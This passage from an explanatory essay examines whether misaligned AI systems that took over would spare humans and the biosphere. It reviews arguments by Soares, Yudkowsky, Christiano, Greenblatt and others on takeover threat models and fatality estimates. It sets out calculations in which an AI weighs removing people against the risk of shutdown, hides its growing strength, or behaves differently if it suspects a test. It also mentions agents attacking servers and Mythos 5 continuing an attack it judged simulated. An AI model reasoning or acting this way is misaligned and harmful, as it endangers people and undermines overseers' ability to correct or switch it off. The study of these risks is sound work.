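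Soares worries most about war between AI systems. Suppose two rival AIs each double their industry every 30 days. If one gets three days ahead by taking land and power from people, its industry will be about 7% larger than its rival's. Three days would make almost no difference to an AI without competitors, but a 7% advantage could decide a war. Soares doesn't expect long fights, because he thinks a single AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is wrong, even AI systems that would rather leave people alone may take these resources to avoid losing, just as armies destroy farmland they have nothing against.

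### Cooperation, avoidance and bargaining

Relations between species show that a conflict of interests doesn't always end with the stronger side destroying or enslaving the weaker. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among them, although the wolves could easily eat their young. The wolves mostly leave the young alone and hunt rodents, which they seem to catch more easily near the monkeys. People could probably exterminate jellyfish if they made it a priority, but swimmers who see one find it easier to swim elsewhere, and most people never think about plankton at all.

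An AI could trade with people, keep out of their way or ignore them. Greater ability would make it easier to destroy people, but also easier to do any of these other things. For instance, an AI that wanted a rare orchid could build robots to search for it, hire people to search, or use robots to find the plants and people to pick them. An AI would also be able to talk to people from the start, whereas humans have little to do with ants partly because they can't talk to them. If they could, people might well hire ants for jobs such as inspecting narrow pipes.

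These examples make extermination look less inevitable, but they are a poor guide to how likely it is. People ignore far more species than they compete with, so a simple count makes coexistence look safer than it is. People also harm species they ignore, for example by clearing forests for farmland. And they treat dangerous animals differently from harmless ones. In Britain they wiped out wolves, which killed sheep, and paid no attention to the plankton around the coast. Humans would resemble the wolves more than the plankton, at least at first, because they can switch an AI off or build a rival.

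Political scientists use the bargaining model of war to ask more exactly when opponents fight. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies the model to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Its basic idea is that war destroys things the two sides could have shared. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates this idea with a country that has an 80% chance of beating a weaker one.

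Suppose an AI takes the place of the stronger country in a dispute with people over resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by going to war. After those losses, the AI can expect 70 from a war and people can expect 10. Any agreement that gives the AI between 70 and 90, and people the rest, is better for both than war.

Goldstein thinks AI systems and humans would often fail to reach such an agreement. They might disagree about who would win, since AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. If the AI expects an 80% chance of victory but people think they have a 50% chance, the AI will want at least 70 of the 100 available and people will want at least 40, so no split can satisfy both.

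An AI that was gaining strength would also find it hard to make a promise that people could believe. Suppose the two sides are dividing resources worth 100, and each side would lose 10 in a war. If the AI has a 50% chance of winning now, people can expect 40 from fighting now. If its chance will be 90% next year, it could then expect 80 from a war, so it would leave people at most 20, whatever it had promised. People therefore have a reason to attack first, even if the AI would have preferred to wait. An AI that foresaw this might hide its progress, which would make the disagreement about its strength worse.

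Human armies can sometimes limit a war by sparing cities and civilians or by stopping at a border. Goldstein points out that AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory of their own, so it would be harder to find limits that both sides could observe. He suggests giving AI systems some territory or a part in democratic politics, measuring their abilities better, and capping how fast those abilities grow. The cap seems the most directly useful, because it would reduce the sudden changes in power that make promises hard to believe.

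The model doesn't cover an AI that is vastly stronger than people. Goldstein compares that case to a person stepping on an anthill, where the stronger side loses almost nothing by fighting and so has almost nothing to gain from a deal.

### Before and after self-sufficiency

Clark's terms allow a simple comparison of the need for workers with the fear of shutdown. Suppose an AI would achieve 100 if it had all the human help it could use and nobody ever interfered. If it accepts people, it loses an expected $d$ to possible shutdowns and achieves $100 - d$. If it successfully removes them, it loses their help and achieves $100 - S$. If it tries to remove them and fails, it achieves nothing. Removal is then the better choice only if the chance of success, $q$, satisfies

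$$q > \frac{100 - d}{100 - S}$$

The numbers in the table are invented.

| The AI's situation | Value of human help ($S$) | Expected loss to shutdowns ($d$) | Result if it accepts people | Result if it removes them | Chance of success it would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It depends on people completely | 100 | 10 | 90 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| It has just become self-sufficient | 60 | 10 | 90 | 40 | No chance is high enough |
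| People add only a little | 5 | 10 | 90 | 95 | 95% |
| People add only a little and are likely to shut it down | 5 | 50 | 50 | 95 | 53% |
| It is far stronger than people | 0 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 100 | 99.99% |

The second row shows why an AI wouldn't necessarily turn on people as soon as it could survive without them. Machines that could barely keep the factories open alone would still produce much more with human help. A very patient AI would value that help less, because it could rebuild slowly by itself and lose only time.

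The danger is greatest when people have become nearly useless to the AI but can still switch it off. In the fourth row, they are likely to switch it off whatever it does, so it has little to lose by attacking and would accept odds only slightly better than even. People would be safer if the AI expected them to switch it off if it attacked and leave it running otherwise. That may be hard to arrange, since they would also want to switch off an AI that was doing its job badly.

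Guarding people could be better for the AI than either choice in the table. In the third row, suppose that devoting 1 to guards reduced its expected loss to shutdowns from 10 to 1. The AI would then achieve 98 and keep the benefit of human help, whereas removing people would give it only 95 even if it were certain to succeed. In the last row, if devoting 0.001 to guards ended the risk completely, the AI would achieve 99.999, compared with 100 if it were certain to succeed in removing people, so a slight preference for keeping them alive could be enough to make it choose guards.

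## Living things as tools, assigned work and objects of study

An AI that neither needed nor feared people could still have reasons to deal with living things. Its developers might have asked it to cure a disease. It might find that cells make some things better than factories do, or want to know how living things work. It could have any of these reasons without wanting to take over land or energy.

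### Work that people assign

People ask AI systems to look for drugs, design proteins and improve crops, so an AI's goals can be about living things from the start. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how Claude designed proteins for 15 biological targets with very little human involvement. Two versions of the model had success rates above 20% overall, though the rate for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90%. An AI with a task like this cares about its target but may be indifferent to the rest of the biological world.

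Thorstad quotes an example from Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) of how such a goal could go wrong. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, it has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds.

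One death every 3.5 seconds is about nine million deaths a year. If the tests killed one person in a hundred, 81 million people would die, so the plan would save more lives than it took only if it brought the cure forward by more than nine years. But the goal in Russell's example depends only on the time until a cure, not on the number of deaths. An AI with only that goal would induce the tumours even if doing so brought the cure forward by a single hour.

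Much simpler agents have made similar mistakes with simulated plants. Thorstad describes one whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful and chopping as fast as possible worked well, then moved somewhere new and destroyed the forest there.

Thorstad replies that Russell's example assumes a machine with a primitive understanding of instructions. Current language models understand a lot about morality, and he cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini's argument that this makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. GPT-4o's refusal to give people tumours fits this view, but Turner's objection that an AI can know what people want and not do it still applies.

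Thorstad's reply is also more convincing for tumours than for ordinary environmental damage. Language models are trained on text in which people almost always condemn giving someone cancer, but that text also includes many approving accounts of farmers draining marshes. An AI asked to grow more wheat might drain a wet meadow because people have often done the same.

Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about their true objective, which he expects to make them more deferential. Suppose the farming AI values the extra wheat at 1, but thinks there is a one in ten chance that the meadow matters 20 times as much to people as the wheat. The expected loss from draining the meadow is then 2, which is more than the wheat is worth, so the AI has a reason to ask first. It would have no such reason if it were certain that only wheat mattered.

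### An enzyme system and a dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its models had made a discovery in biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the models needed "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes.

About 950 AI agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and chose 20 for a closer look. One agent noticed that some viruses that infect bacteria have a row of repeated DNA segments beside two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein. Anthropic's preprint *Autonomous AI agents discover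 reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains that ordinary search software sorts genes by features people chose in advance, so it can miss a pattern like this. Nobody at Anthropic knows yet what the system does.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that they had used Claude for three of those years and had shown it an unpublished manuscript about the enzymes. Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic denies training Claude on any user transcripts and says it knew of no published work on the enzyme system.

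The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. Anthropic claims only that Claude was apparently first to recognise important features of the wider system, including the repeats. Mestre says his group had found those more than a year earlier. He accepts that the overlap could be a coincidence, and that nobody can tell without a closer look at what the agents did.

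The dispute is about whether Claude reached the result independently. Either way, the agents studied these genes because Anthropic had told them to. They searched stored data and did not alter any living thing. Human scientists carry out all the laboratory experiments, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has not ruled out letting Claude operate the equipment.

Assigned work would mostly give an AI reason to alter living things, because people usually ask for help when they want something changed. A cure changes a patient's body, and a breeding programme changes a crop. The work protects what the person assigning it values, such as the patient or a nature reserve, but it can harm or replace other life nearby. For example, a new variety of wheat can make it profitable to plough up a meadow.

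### Cells as factories

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an advanced AI to take an interest in biology because cells already do much of what an engineer would want from a factory. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of algae, which run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Their cells, like all others, contain ribosomes, which assemble proteins by following genetic instructions. Different instructions produce different proteins, some of which help build other materials, such as bone and wood.

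Algae can copy themselves, which no existing factory can do. A gram of algae that doubled daily would become a tonne in 20 days, though in practice it would soon run short of light and nutrients.

But Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI to keep using cells. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond or iron. They think evolution relied on proteins because a small mutation often turns one working protein into a slightly different one. An engineer doesn't need that property and can use stronger materials. They give the example of Freitas's theoretical design for an artificial red blood cell, which would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume.

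On this view, an AI would use ribosomes to make its first tiny tools, use those tools to make stronger ones, and eventually stop needing cells. It would have a strong interest in keeping and altering a few kinds of cell at first, but would later have reason to replace them.

### Doubts about tiny machines

Chemists have long disagreed about whether machines could build things by putting molecules in place one at a time. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued that the machine's "fingers" would be too thick to work in such a small space and that atoms would stick to them. In the *Drexler Smalley Debate*, Eric Drexler answered that enzymes and ribosomes position molecules without these fingers, and that his proposed machines wouldn't need them either.

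The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says Smalley then agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry. Smalley's new argument was that such chemistry needs water. The institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* quotes Drexler's 2004 reply that no scientist had been willing to endorse this claim. The lack of endorsement is some evidence against the claim but doesn't show it is wrong.

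If precise manufacturing has to take place in water with enzyme-like tools, an AI that wanted to do it would have a lasting reason to work with cells or something much like them. If Drexler is right that it doesn't, the AI could move on to dry machines made of harder materials.

Nobody has yet built the dry machines. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by a computational physicist, describes a project that Freitas and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They hoped to have working prototypes and a way to run many of them in parallel by 2023, and to sell molecular factories by 2030. As far as the physicist could tell, all of their publications were theoretical or computational. They had less money than they wanted, so the project's slow progress doesn't prove that the idea is impossible.

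Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could solve these problems mostly by thinking, with a fairly short period of experiments. If they are wrong, the expected gain from this use of biology is much smaller. They don't base their case on it. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the technologies in their story speculative, and they say elsewhere that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even without tiny machines.

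An AI might do better with ordinary robots. One reader of the physicist's post asked why anyone would build microscopic self-copying machines before larger ones, which seem easier. Mines and chip factories already exist, and an AI could improve them gradually. Robots can also do jobs that algae can't, such as laying cable.

Cells have a clearer advantage in chemistry. According to FutureHouse, enzymes can speed up reactions by a factor of a million or more in water at room temperature, but evolution has produced only the enzymes that organisms needed. An AI that wanted other chemicals would therefore have a reason to alter enzymes as well as use existing ones. It would keep doing so as long as a vat of modified yeast used fewer resources than a chemical plant with the same output.

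A reason to keep yeast in a vat doesn't apply to whales, but wild species could still be useful as sources of parts such as enzymes. According to Anthropic's announcement, an enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring became the basis of a standard method for copying DNA. Nobody could have known in advance that this bacterium was worth saving. An AI that expected to need new enzymes would therefore have some reason to preserve many species, at least until it had recorded their genes.

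### Computing with living neurons

Living cells can also process information. In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 human and mouse neurons on a chip had learned to play the video game Pong. Electrical signals to the neurons indicated the ball's position, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. They improved within minutes but still played badly. In 2025, the company began selling a computer that contains human neurons and can keep them alive for up to six months.

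Neurons are attractive as tools because they use very little energy. A human brain has about 86 billion of them and runs on about 20 watts. At that rate, the 800,000 neurons in the Pong experiment would have used about 0.2 milliwatts. But the pumps and heaters that keep the cells fed and warm use far more.

Neurons are also slow. Yudkowsky and Soares note that transistors switch on and off tens of millions of times faster than the fastest neurons. An AI that already runs on chips would have to translate its work into a form neurons could handle, and when the cells died, it would lose whatever they had learned. So for now, an AI has very little reason to use living tissue. Better methods might change that, but even then the AI would want cells it could grow in a dish, and would gain nothing from a healthy animal or a forest.

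### Whether a curious AI would keep life

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity's survival because a universe with people in it is more interesting. Similarly, Schmidhuber, who expects most advanced AI systems to leave for space, says they will be fascinated by life in general, at least until they fully understand it.

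Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI can seek information without enjoying it. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they explain that an AI could estimate how useful a piece of information might be and investigate when the likely benefit was large enough. It could even set aside time for questions that seem pointless, because some of them turn out to be useful. So intelligence doesn't guarantee the kind of curiosity Musk has in mind. But he wants to build curiosity in deliberately, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

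Schmidhuber's condition is a more serious problem. Suppose an AI has a data centre beside a wood, and what it learns from the wood is worth 100 days of computing in the first year and half as much in each later year. If clearing the wood would gain it ten days of computing a year, it should study the wood for four years and clear it in the fifth, when the year's learning would be worth only 6.25 days. It would keep the wood permanently only if the trees and animals kept providing new things to learn that were worth at least ten days every year.

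In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI could almost certainly make something more interesting than humans out of the same matter and energy. That seems plausible, but if a curious AI had plenty of other material, it could keep humans and still make the more interesting thing. Living things contain little that an AI couldn't get elsewhere, and their unusual history would be hard to recreate.

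An AI could also keep records instead of living things. If it stored one genome from each of about nine million species, at a gigabyte each, the collection would fill 4,500 two-terabyte memory cards, which would fit in a one-litre milk carton. For people, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine preserved brains or a digital file of how a person's atoms used to be arranged.

Genomes leave out much about living things, such as the songs that whales learn from each other and how a forest recovers from a fire. Anthropic's agents found an enzyme system in stored sequences, but discovering what it does will take laboratory work. An AI that destroyed living things after recording their genes might later find that it needed information the genes didn't contain.

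Even an AI that needed living subjects might not need many. A random survey of 10,000 people measures most opinions to within about one percentage point, and asking the other eight billion would add little. An AI that was curious about people in general might therefore need to keep only a sample. It would have a reason to keep everyone only if it was interested in each person's life.

An AI's interest in living things could also harm them. An ecologist studying how wolves affect a valley can remove them from one valley and leave them in another. An AI that studied life in this way would preserve some living things for comparison and alter or kill others. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome would probably be horrible if an AI found something like humans the most fascinating thing possible, because it could want to study people without wanting their lives to go well.

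## What it would cost an AI to leave life alone

An AI might be mildly curious about living things or mildly fond of them. Whether that would save them depends on how much the AI would give up by leaving them alone. Under the rule $G > C + W$, the AI holds back if the weight $W$ it gives to life is at least $G - C$, its net gain from acting. It would have to care a lot about life to hold back if using up the Earth would gain it a tenth of everything it might ever own, but very little if it would gain only a trillionth.

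In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. Most of that gain comes from speed. An AI that builds industry as fast as possible will wreck the human habitat, so keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by something "more like a month than a year".

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

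### From a delay to a share of the universe

An AI that starts later can reach less of the universe, because the accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of range for good. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still close enough for something leaving the Earth to affect them, and that the volume containing them shrinks by about one part in five billion each year. A month's delay therefore loses

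$$\frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-11}$$

or one part in 60 billion. A loss of one billionth corresponds to a delay of five years, and a loss of one trillionth to a delay of less than two days, so Christiano's guess of about a month fits within his range. He adds that people who expect AI to develop as suddenly as Soares does should expect a delay of hours or days. An hour's delay would lose about one part in 44 trillion.

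Ord's proportions are much the same for spacecraft at any speed from 2% of the speed of light upwards. They depend on the standard model of cosmology and would change if the expansion of space turned out not to be accelerating. He concludes that a civilisation has no need to rush. A million years' delay would lose only 0.02% of the reachable galaxies, and a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by one part in five billion.

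The delay to the AI's expansion matters far more than the energy and materials it would leave behind. By Ord's figures, each second of delay puts thousands more stars out of reach. An AI that could reach other galaxies would therefore lose more from a delay of a thousandth of a second than from leaving people the Sun forever. The Earth and the Sun are valuable to it mainly because its expansion has to start there.

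### A star for each person

One part in 60 billion is still a very large number of stars. In a comment on Greenblatt's post, a reader imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 and its own use of a star as a gain of 1,000, and expects it to slow its expansion to avoid killing people. To this AI, the deaths of all 8.1 billion people would be as bad as losing 8.1 million stars. If each second of delay loses 3,000 stars, it would accept a delay of at most 45 minutes. To accept a month's delay, which would lose about eight billion stars, it would have to value each person about as much as a star.

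How much an AI would have to care about people therefore depends on how it combines its goals. An AI that values people and stars on a single scale might need to care about people quite strongly. An AI that sets aside a share of its resources for each thing it values, as a government does in its budget, could easily spare one part in 60 billion. So could an AI that values each extra star less than the one before.

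Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more than that on the environment, on helping aliens, or on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, however, Yudkowsky says that superintelligences that don't care about people won't leave Earth the sunlight it receives, which is about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. The same share of a $170 billion fortune is $77, and a billionaire won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice it.

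These comparisons are compatible, because Yudkowsky's is about an AI that doesn't care at all. A billionaire spends more than $77 on plenty of things he barely cares about. He ignores the stranger because billions of other strangers have an equally good claim to the money. Humans would have a more distinctive claim on an AI, since they built it and it learned from their writing. That doesn't guarantee it would care about them.

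### Earth, shelters and digital copies

An AI that used as few resources as possible to keep people alive might not preserve the living world around them. Greenblatt thinks that an AI with a very slight motive to spare people could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter, or perhaps scanning their brains and running them as software.

| What the AI keeps | Share of its long-run resources | Other living things |
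|---|---|---|
| The Earth in livable condition | Probably less than a billionth | Mostly survive |
| People in shelters | Less than keeping the Earth livable | Crops and a few other useful species survive |
| People as digital copies | About a trillionth, or less | None need to survive |

A rough calculation shows why keeping people in shelters would take less energy than leaving the biosphere alone. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8.1 billion people need 0.81 terawatts from food. If growing food under lamps took 100 times as much energy as the food contained, feeding everybody would take 81 terawatts. The Earth intercepts more than 2,000 times that much power from the Sun. An AI that wanted the Sun's energy could therefore feed everyone and still take nearly all the light that now reaches forests and oceans.

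A stronger motive wouldn't necessarily lead to a better outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI would need 1 unit of resources to make digital copies of people, 100 to build shelters for them and 1,000 to keep the Earth livable. An AI that valued human survival at 10,000 units would keep the Earth livable if it had no other way to keep people alive. But if it regarded digital copies as survival, it would make the copies and use 999 fewer units. It would choose shelters over copies only if it valued living bodies at an extra 99 units or more, and it would keep the Earth livable only if it valued the Earth at a further 900, either for its own sake or because people wanted to live there.

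An AI with a slight motive to spare humans could save them and little else. To protect whales, it would need to care about whales, or about what people want as well as whether they survive.

### A preference left over from training

Christiano expects AI systems to have messy preferences and thinks there are many ways they could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created them. He could accept an estimate of 50% for the chance that an AI would care at least a little, but not one as low as 10%. Soares thinks that making a highly capable AI care a tiny bit would be almost as hard as making it care properly.

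He also doubts that a weak preference would protect actual people. He suggests that humans who decided to preserve the environment might also want to stop wild animals from suffering, and might change the animals a great deal to do it. An AI could preserve humanity in the same way and end up with something that only resembled it. The reader who proposed the star example expects that an AI with some distorted concern for humans would nearly always simulate crude versions of them that constantly praised its work.

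Soares's objection applies mainly to an AI that wants something like humans to exist. Another commenter suggests that AI systems trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI would avoid harming any humans or intelligent octopuses it found, but would not want to create them if there weren't any. The commenter thinks this respect might extend to animals.

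This kind of restraint seems easier to learn from human writing than a precise idea of human welfare, but it may be narrow. The Hugging Face agents left a researcher alone while attacking a company's servers, and people who think it wrong to hurt animals still build roads through their habitats. Similarly, a norm against interference might protect people from deliberate harm but not protect the air they breathe.

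### Ants, horses and cows

An AI might also spare people because they have something to trade. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own. If people can punish theft without losing too much themselves, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes only part of what they have, so that they stay.

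Even if people can do neither, the AI may prefer a yearly tax to taking everything at once, because people who lose everything produce less afterwards. Let $S$ be what it gets in the year it takes everything, $s$ what it gets in each later year, and $T$ the yearly tax. Let $\delta$ be the value today of one unit that arrives next year. A tax is at least as good for the AI when

$$\delta(S - s) \geq S - T$$

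If $S$ is 100, $T$ is 30 and $s$ is 5, the AI prefers the tax at any discount rate below about 36% a year. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, people cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. He warns that giving an AI short-term preferences, which some researchers recommend to prevent power-seeking, could make theft more attractive to it.

The model assumes that the AI would get less after taking everything than from the tax. That may be false once machines can make better use of the land. If robots on the same land would produce 40 a year, $s$ is 40 and taking everything is better for the AI at every discount rate, so its patience would not protect people.

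An AI could explain a job to a person, which people can't do with ants, but being able to communicate may not be enough for trade to protect people. Horses understood enough to do their jobs, and could still pull a cart after cars arrived, but for most of them the work was no longer worth the cost of keeping them. Thompson argues that an AI could leave zinc production to people even if it were better at it, because its computing time would have more valuable uses. That would give people work, but the work might not pay for the land and energy they need.

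People still keep cows because they want what cows produce. Soares expects the number of cows to fall if laboratories learn to grow meat well, and he thinks an AI would take people apart once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. Being useful hasn't given cows much control over their lives. Thompson accepts that his model would allow an AI to enslave people, though he argues that the AI would feed, heal and educate them as far as this increased their output.

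Thompson suggests that if an AI were self-sufficient and didn't want anything people make, people could still pay it to pollute less. They would need to have something else it wanted, so this would work better before an AI took over than afterwards.

### Payment from elsewhere

Someone other than humans might pay an AI to keep humans alive. Greenblatt mentions aliens that the AI could meet as it expanded. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, but it could store the scans without keeping anyone alive in the meantime.

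Some decision theorists think an AI could also have a reason to cooperate with agents it will never meet, an idea called evidential cooperation in large worlds. In a very large universe, many agents might reason in almost the same way as the AI. If the AI spares the species that built it, this is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are also making small sacrifices for others' goals, including the AI's.

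Suppose these distant agents could advance the AI's goals by as much as an extra billionth of its resources would. Using one part in 60 billion of its resources to spare people would then be worthwhile if doing so raised the AI's estimate of the chance that the agents cooperate by at least 1.7 percentage points. Christiano thinks this kind of reasoning is enough to make an AI care very slightly about anything that matters a great deal to an evolved civilisation.

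In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares rejects the suggestion that an AI would leave humanity a few stars as its side of a bargain. Agents that can check each other's reasoning may be able to rely on each other's promises, but people can't check whether an AI they are about to release would keep its word. They would release it either way, so it would gain nothing by keeping its word. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues more generally that even if this sort of reasoning maximizes an agent's expected results, the agents that use it won't necessarily acquire the most resources.

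An AI might also worry that it is in a simulation. Christiano suggests that humans could simulate AI systems that wrongly believe they have won a conflict, and reward the ones that behave kindly. Suppose an AI thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is in such a test, and the reward is worth a thousandth of what it could otherwise gain. The expected reward is one billionth of that gain, or 60 times what it would lose from a month's delay.

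Soares replies that too few simulators would care about humans in particular, and that whatever resources they offered would be spread over many other things, such as giant gold obelisks. Greenblatt thinks that even a tiny fraction of powerful beings could be enough, because sparing people would take so few resources. They disagree about how much these beings would offer, and there is no evidence about that. Some simulators might also reward an AI for killing people.

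The argument also works only if an AI becomes more careful when it suspects a test, but Mythos 5 continued its attack after concluding that its surroundings were simulated.

### When a slight motive is not enough

These motives could all be too weak if the AI is impatient. Greenblatt thinks a slight motive might not be enough if a month's delay made the AI lose much more than a millionth of what it cares about. The table compares several AI systems facing the same delay.

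| The AI's situation | What it loses from a month's delay |
|---|---|
| It has no rivals and cares only about how much it eventually reaches | One part in 60 billion |
| It has a discount rate of 0.0012% a year | One part in a million |
| It has a discount rate of 12% a year | Nearly 1% |
| It is racing an equal rival, and both double their industry every month | A third of its share |

The second row requires a surprising amount of patience. At 0.0012% a year, a result 1,000 years away is worth only about 1.2% less than the same result today. An AI could seem extraordinarily patient by human standards and still count a month's delay as a loss tens of thousands of times as large as the first AI does. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would also make an AI less interested in taking over and more willing to accept a deal with people.

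In the last row, the AI would own a third of all industry instead of half if it paused for a month while its rival carried on. If both paused, neither would lose share, so AI systems that could make reliable agreements could spare people while giving up little. But they might not think to do so. A commenter on Soares's post imagines AI systems dividing up the universe and forgetting to include humanity in the negotiations.

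Even a single AI with no rivals might forget to leave life alone. Most people would rather not step on ants, but few spend even a billionth of their lives, about two and a half seconds in 80 years, watching where they step to avoid them. Greenblatt notes that human organisations almost never manage to carry out extremely small priorities that need few resources and are unlike the rest of their work. He thinks AI systems running a huge industrial expansion might do better. For instance, they could assign a copy to the task if any of them thought it worth doing.

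### An estimate of the deaths

Greenblatt combines these considerations to estimate what would happen to people if misaligned AI systems took over. He defines a takeover as the systems gaining effectively all power by means other than deals they largely keep. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if they are scanned or rewired against their will, but not if they consent to become digital copies.

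| Step | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive | 85% | Guess |
| A slight motive isn't enough | 20% | Guess |
| The same, allowing for a 30% chance that the motive is large | 15% | Guess |
| The AI has a motive and it is enough | 72% | 85% × 85% |
| Industry kills a large share of people | 25% | The remaining 28%, less a little because some AI systems may not want to expand quickly |
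| Industry kills everyone | 15% | Guess |
| An AI that wants to kill or change people wipes them out | 4% | Guess |
| The takeover itself kills everyone, if industry doesn't | 5% | Guess |
| Extinction from any cause | About 25% | Roughly the sum of the last three |
| Share of people who die if humanity survives | 35% | Rough combination of the other risks |
| Expected share of people who die | About 50% | 25% + (75% × 35%) |

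The multiplication adds little certainty, because almost every input is a guess. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Such estimates can also be unstable. A commenter on Soares's post first gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then said about a third in the same discussion, and later changed the figure to 20%.

The first row has the largest effect. Greenblatt thinks an AI with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of its industry. A simple way to vary his estimate is to assume that industry kills everyone whenever the AI lacks that motive, and otherwise leaves some survivors. This assumption reproduces his 15% estimate for extinction through industry. The table below keeps his other figures and treats the three causes of extinction as independent.

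| Chance that the AI has at least a slight motive | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 44% |
| 85% (Greenblatt) | 22% | 50% |
| 50% | 54% | 70% |
| 12% | 89% | 93% |

The last row is close to the view of the reader who gave the star example. That reader puts the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%, with about 1% for preferences from training, 1% for trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5 to 10% for trade with aliens. Much of the difference between a one in four chance of extinction and near certainty therefore depends on assumptions about AI motives that nobody can yet test.

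Another reader objects that the estimate gives too much weight to outcomes in which billions die and the rest survive. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and the AI would then either lose or have a reason to kill them all. This objection could raise or lower the estimate, depending on how early people noticed.

The estimate also counts only humans. If an AI moved everyone into shelters and then boiled the oceans, Greenblatt's method would count no deaths. He gives a 30% chance that an AI would have a large motive to keep humans alive, meaning it would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to doing so. That is over a million times the share he thinks preserving the Earth would take, but the AI could satisfy this motive without keeping any wild animals alive.
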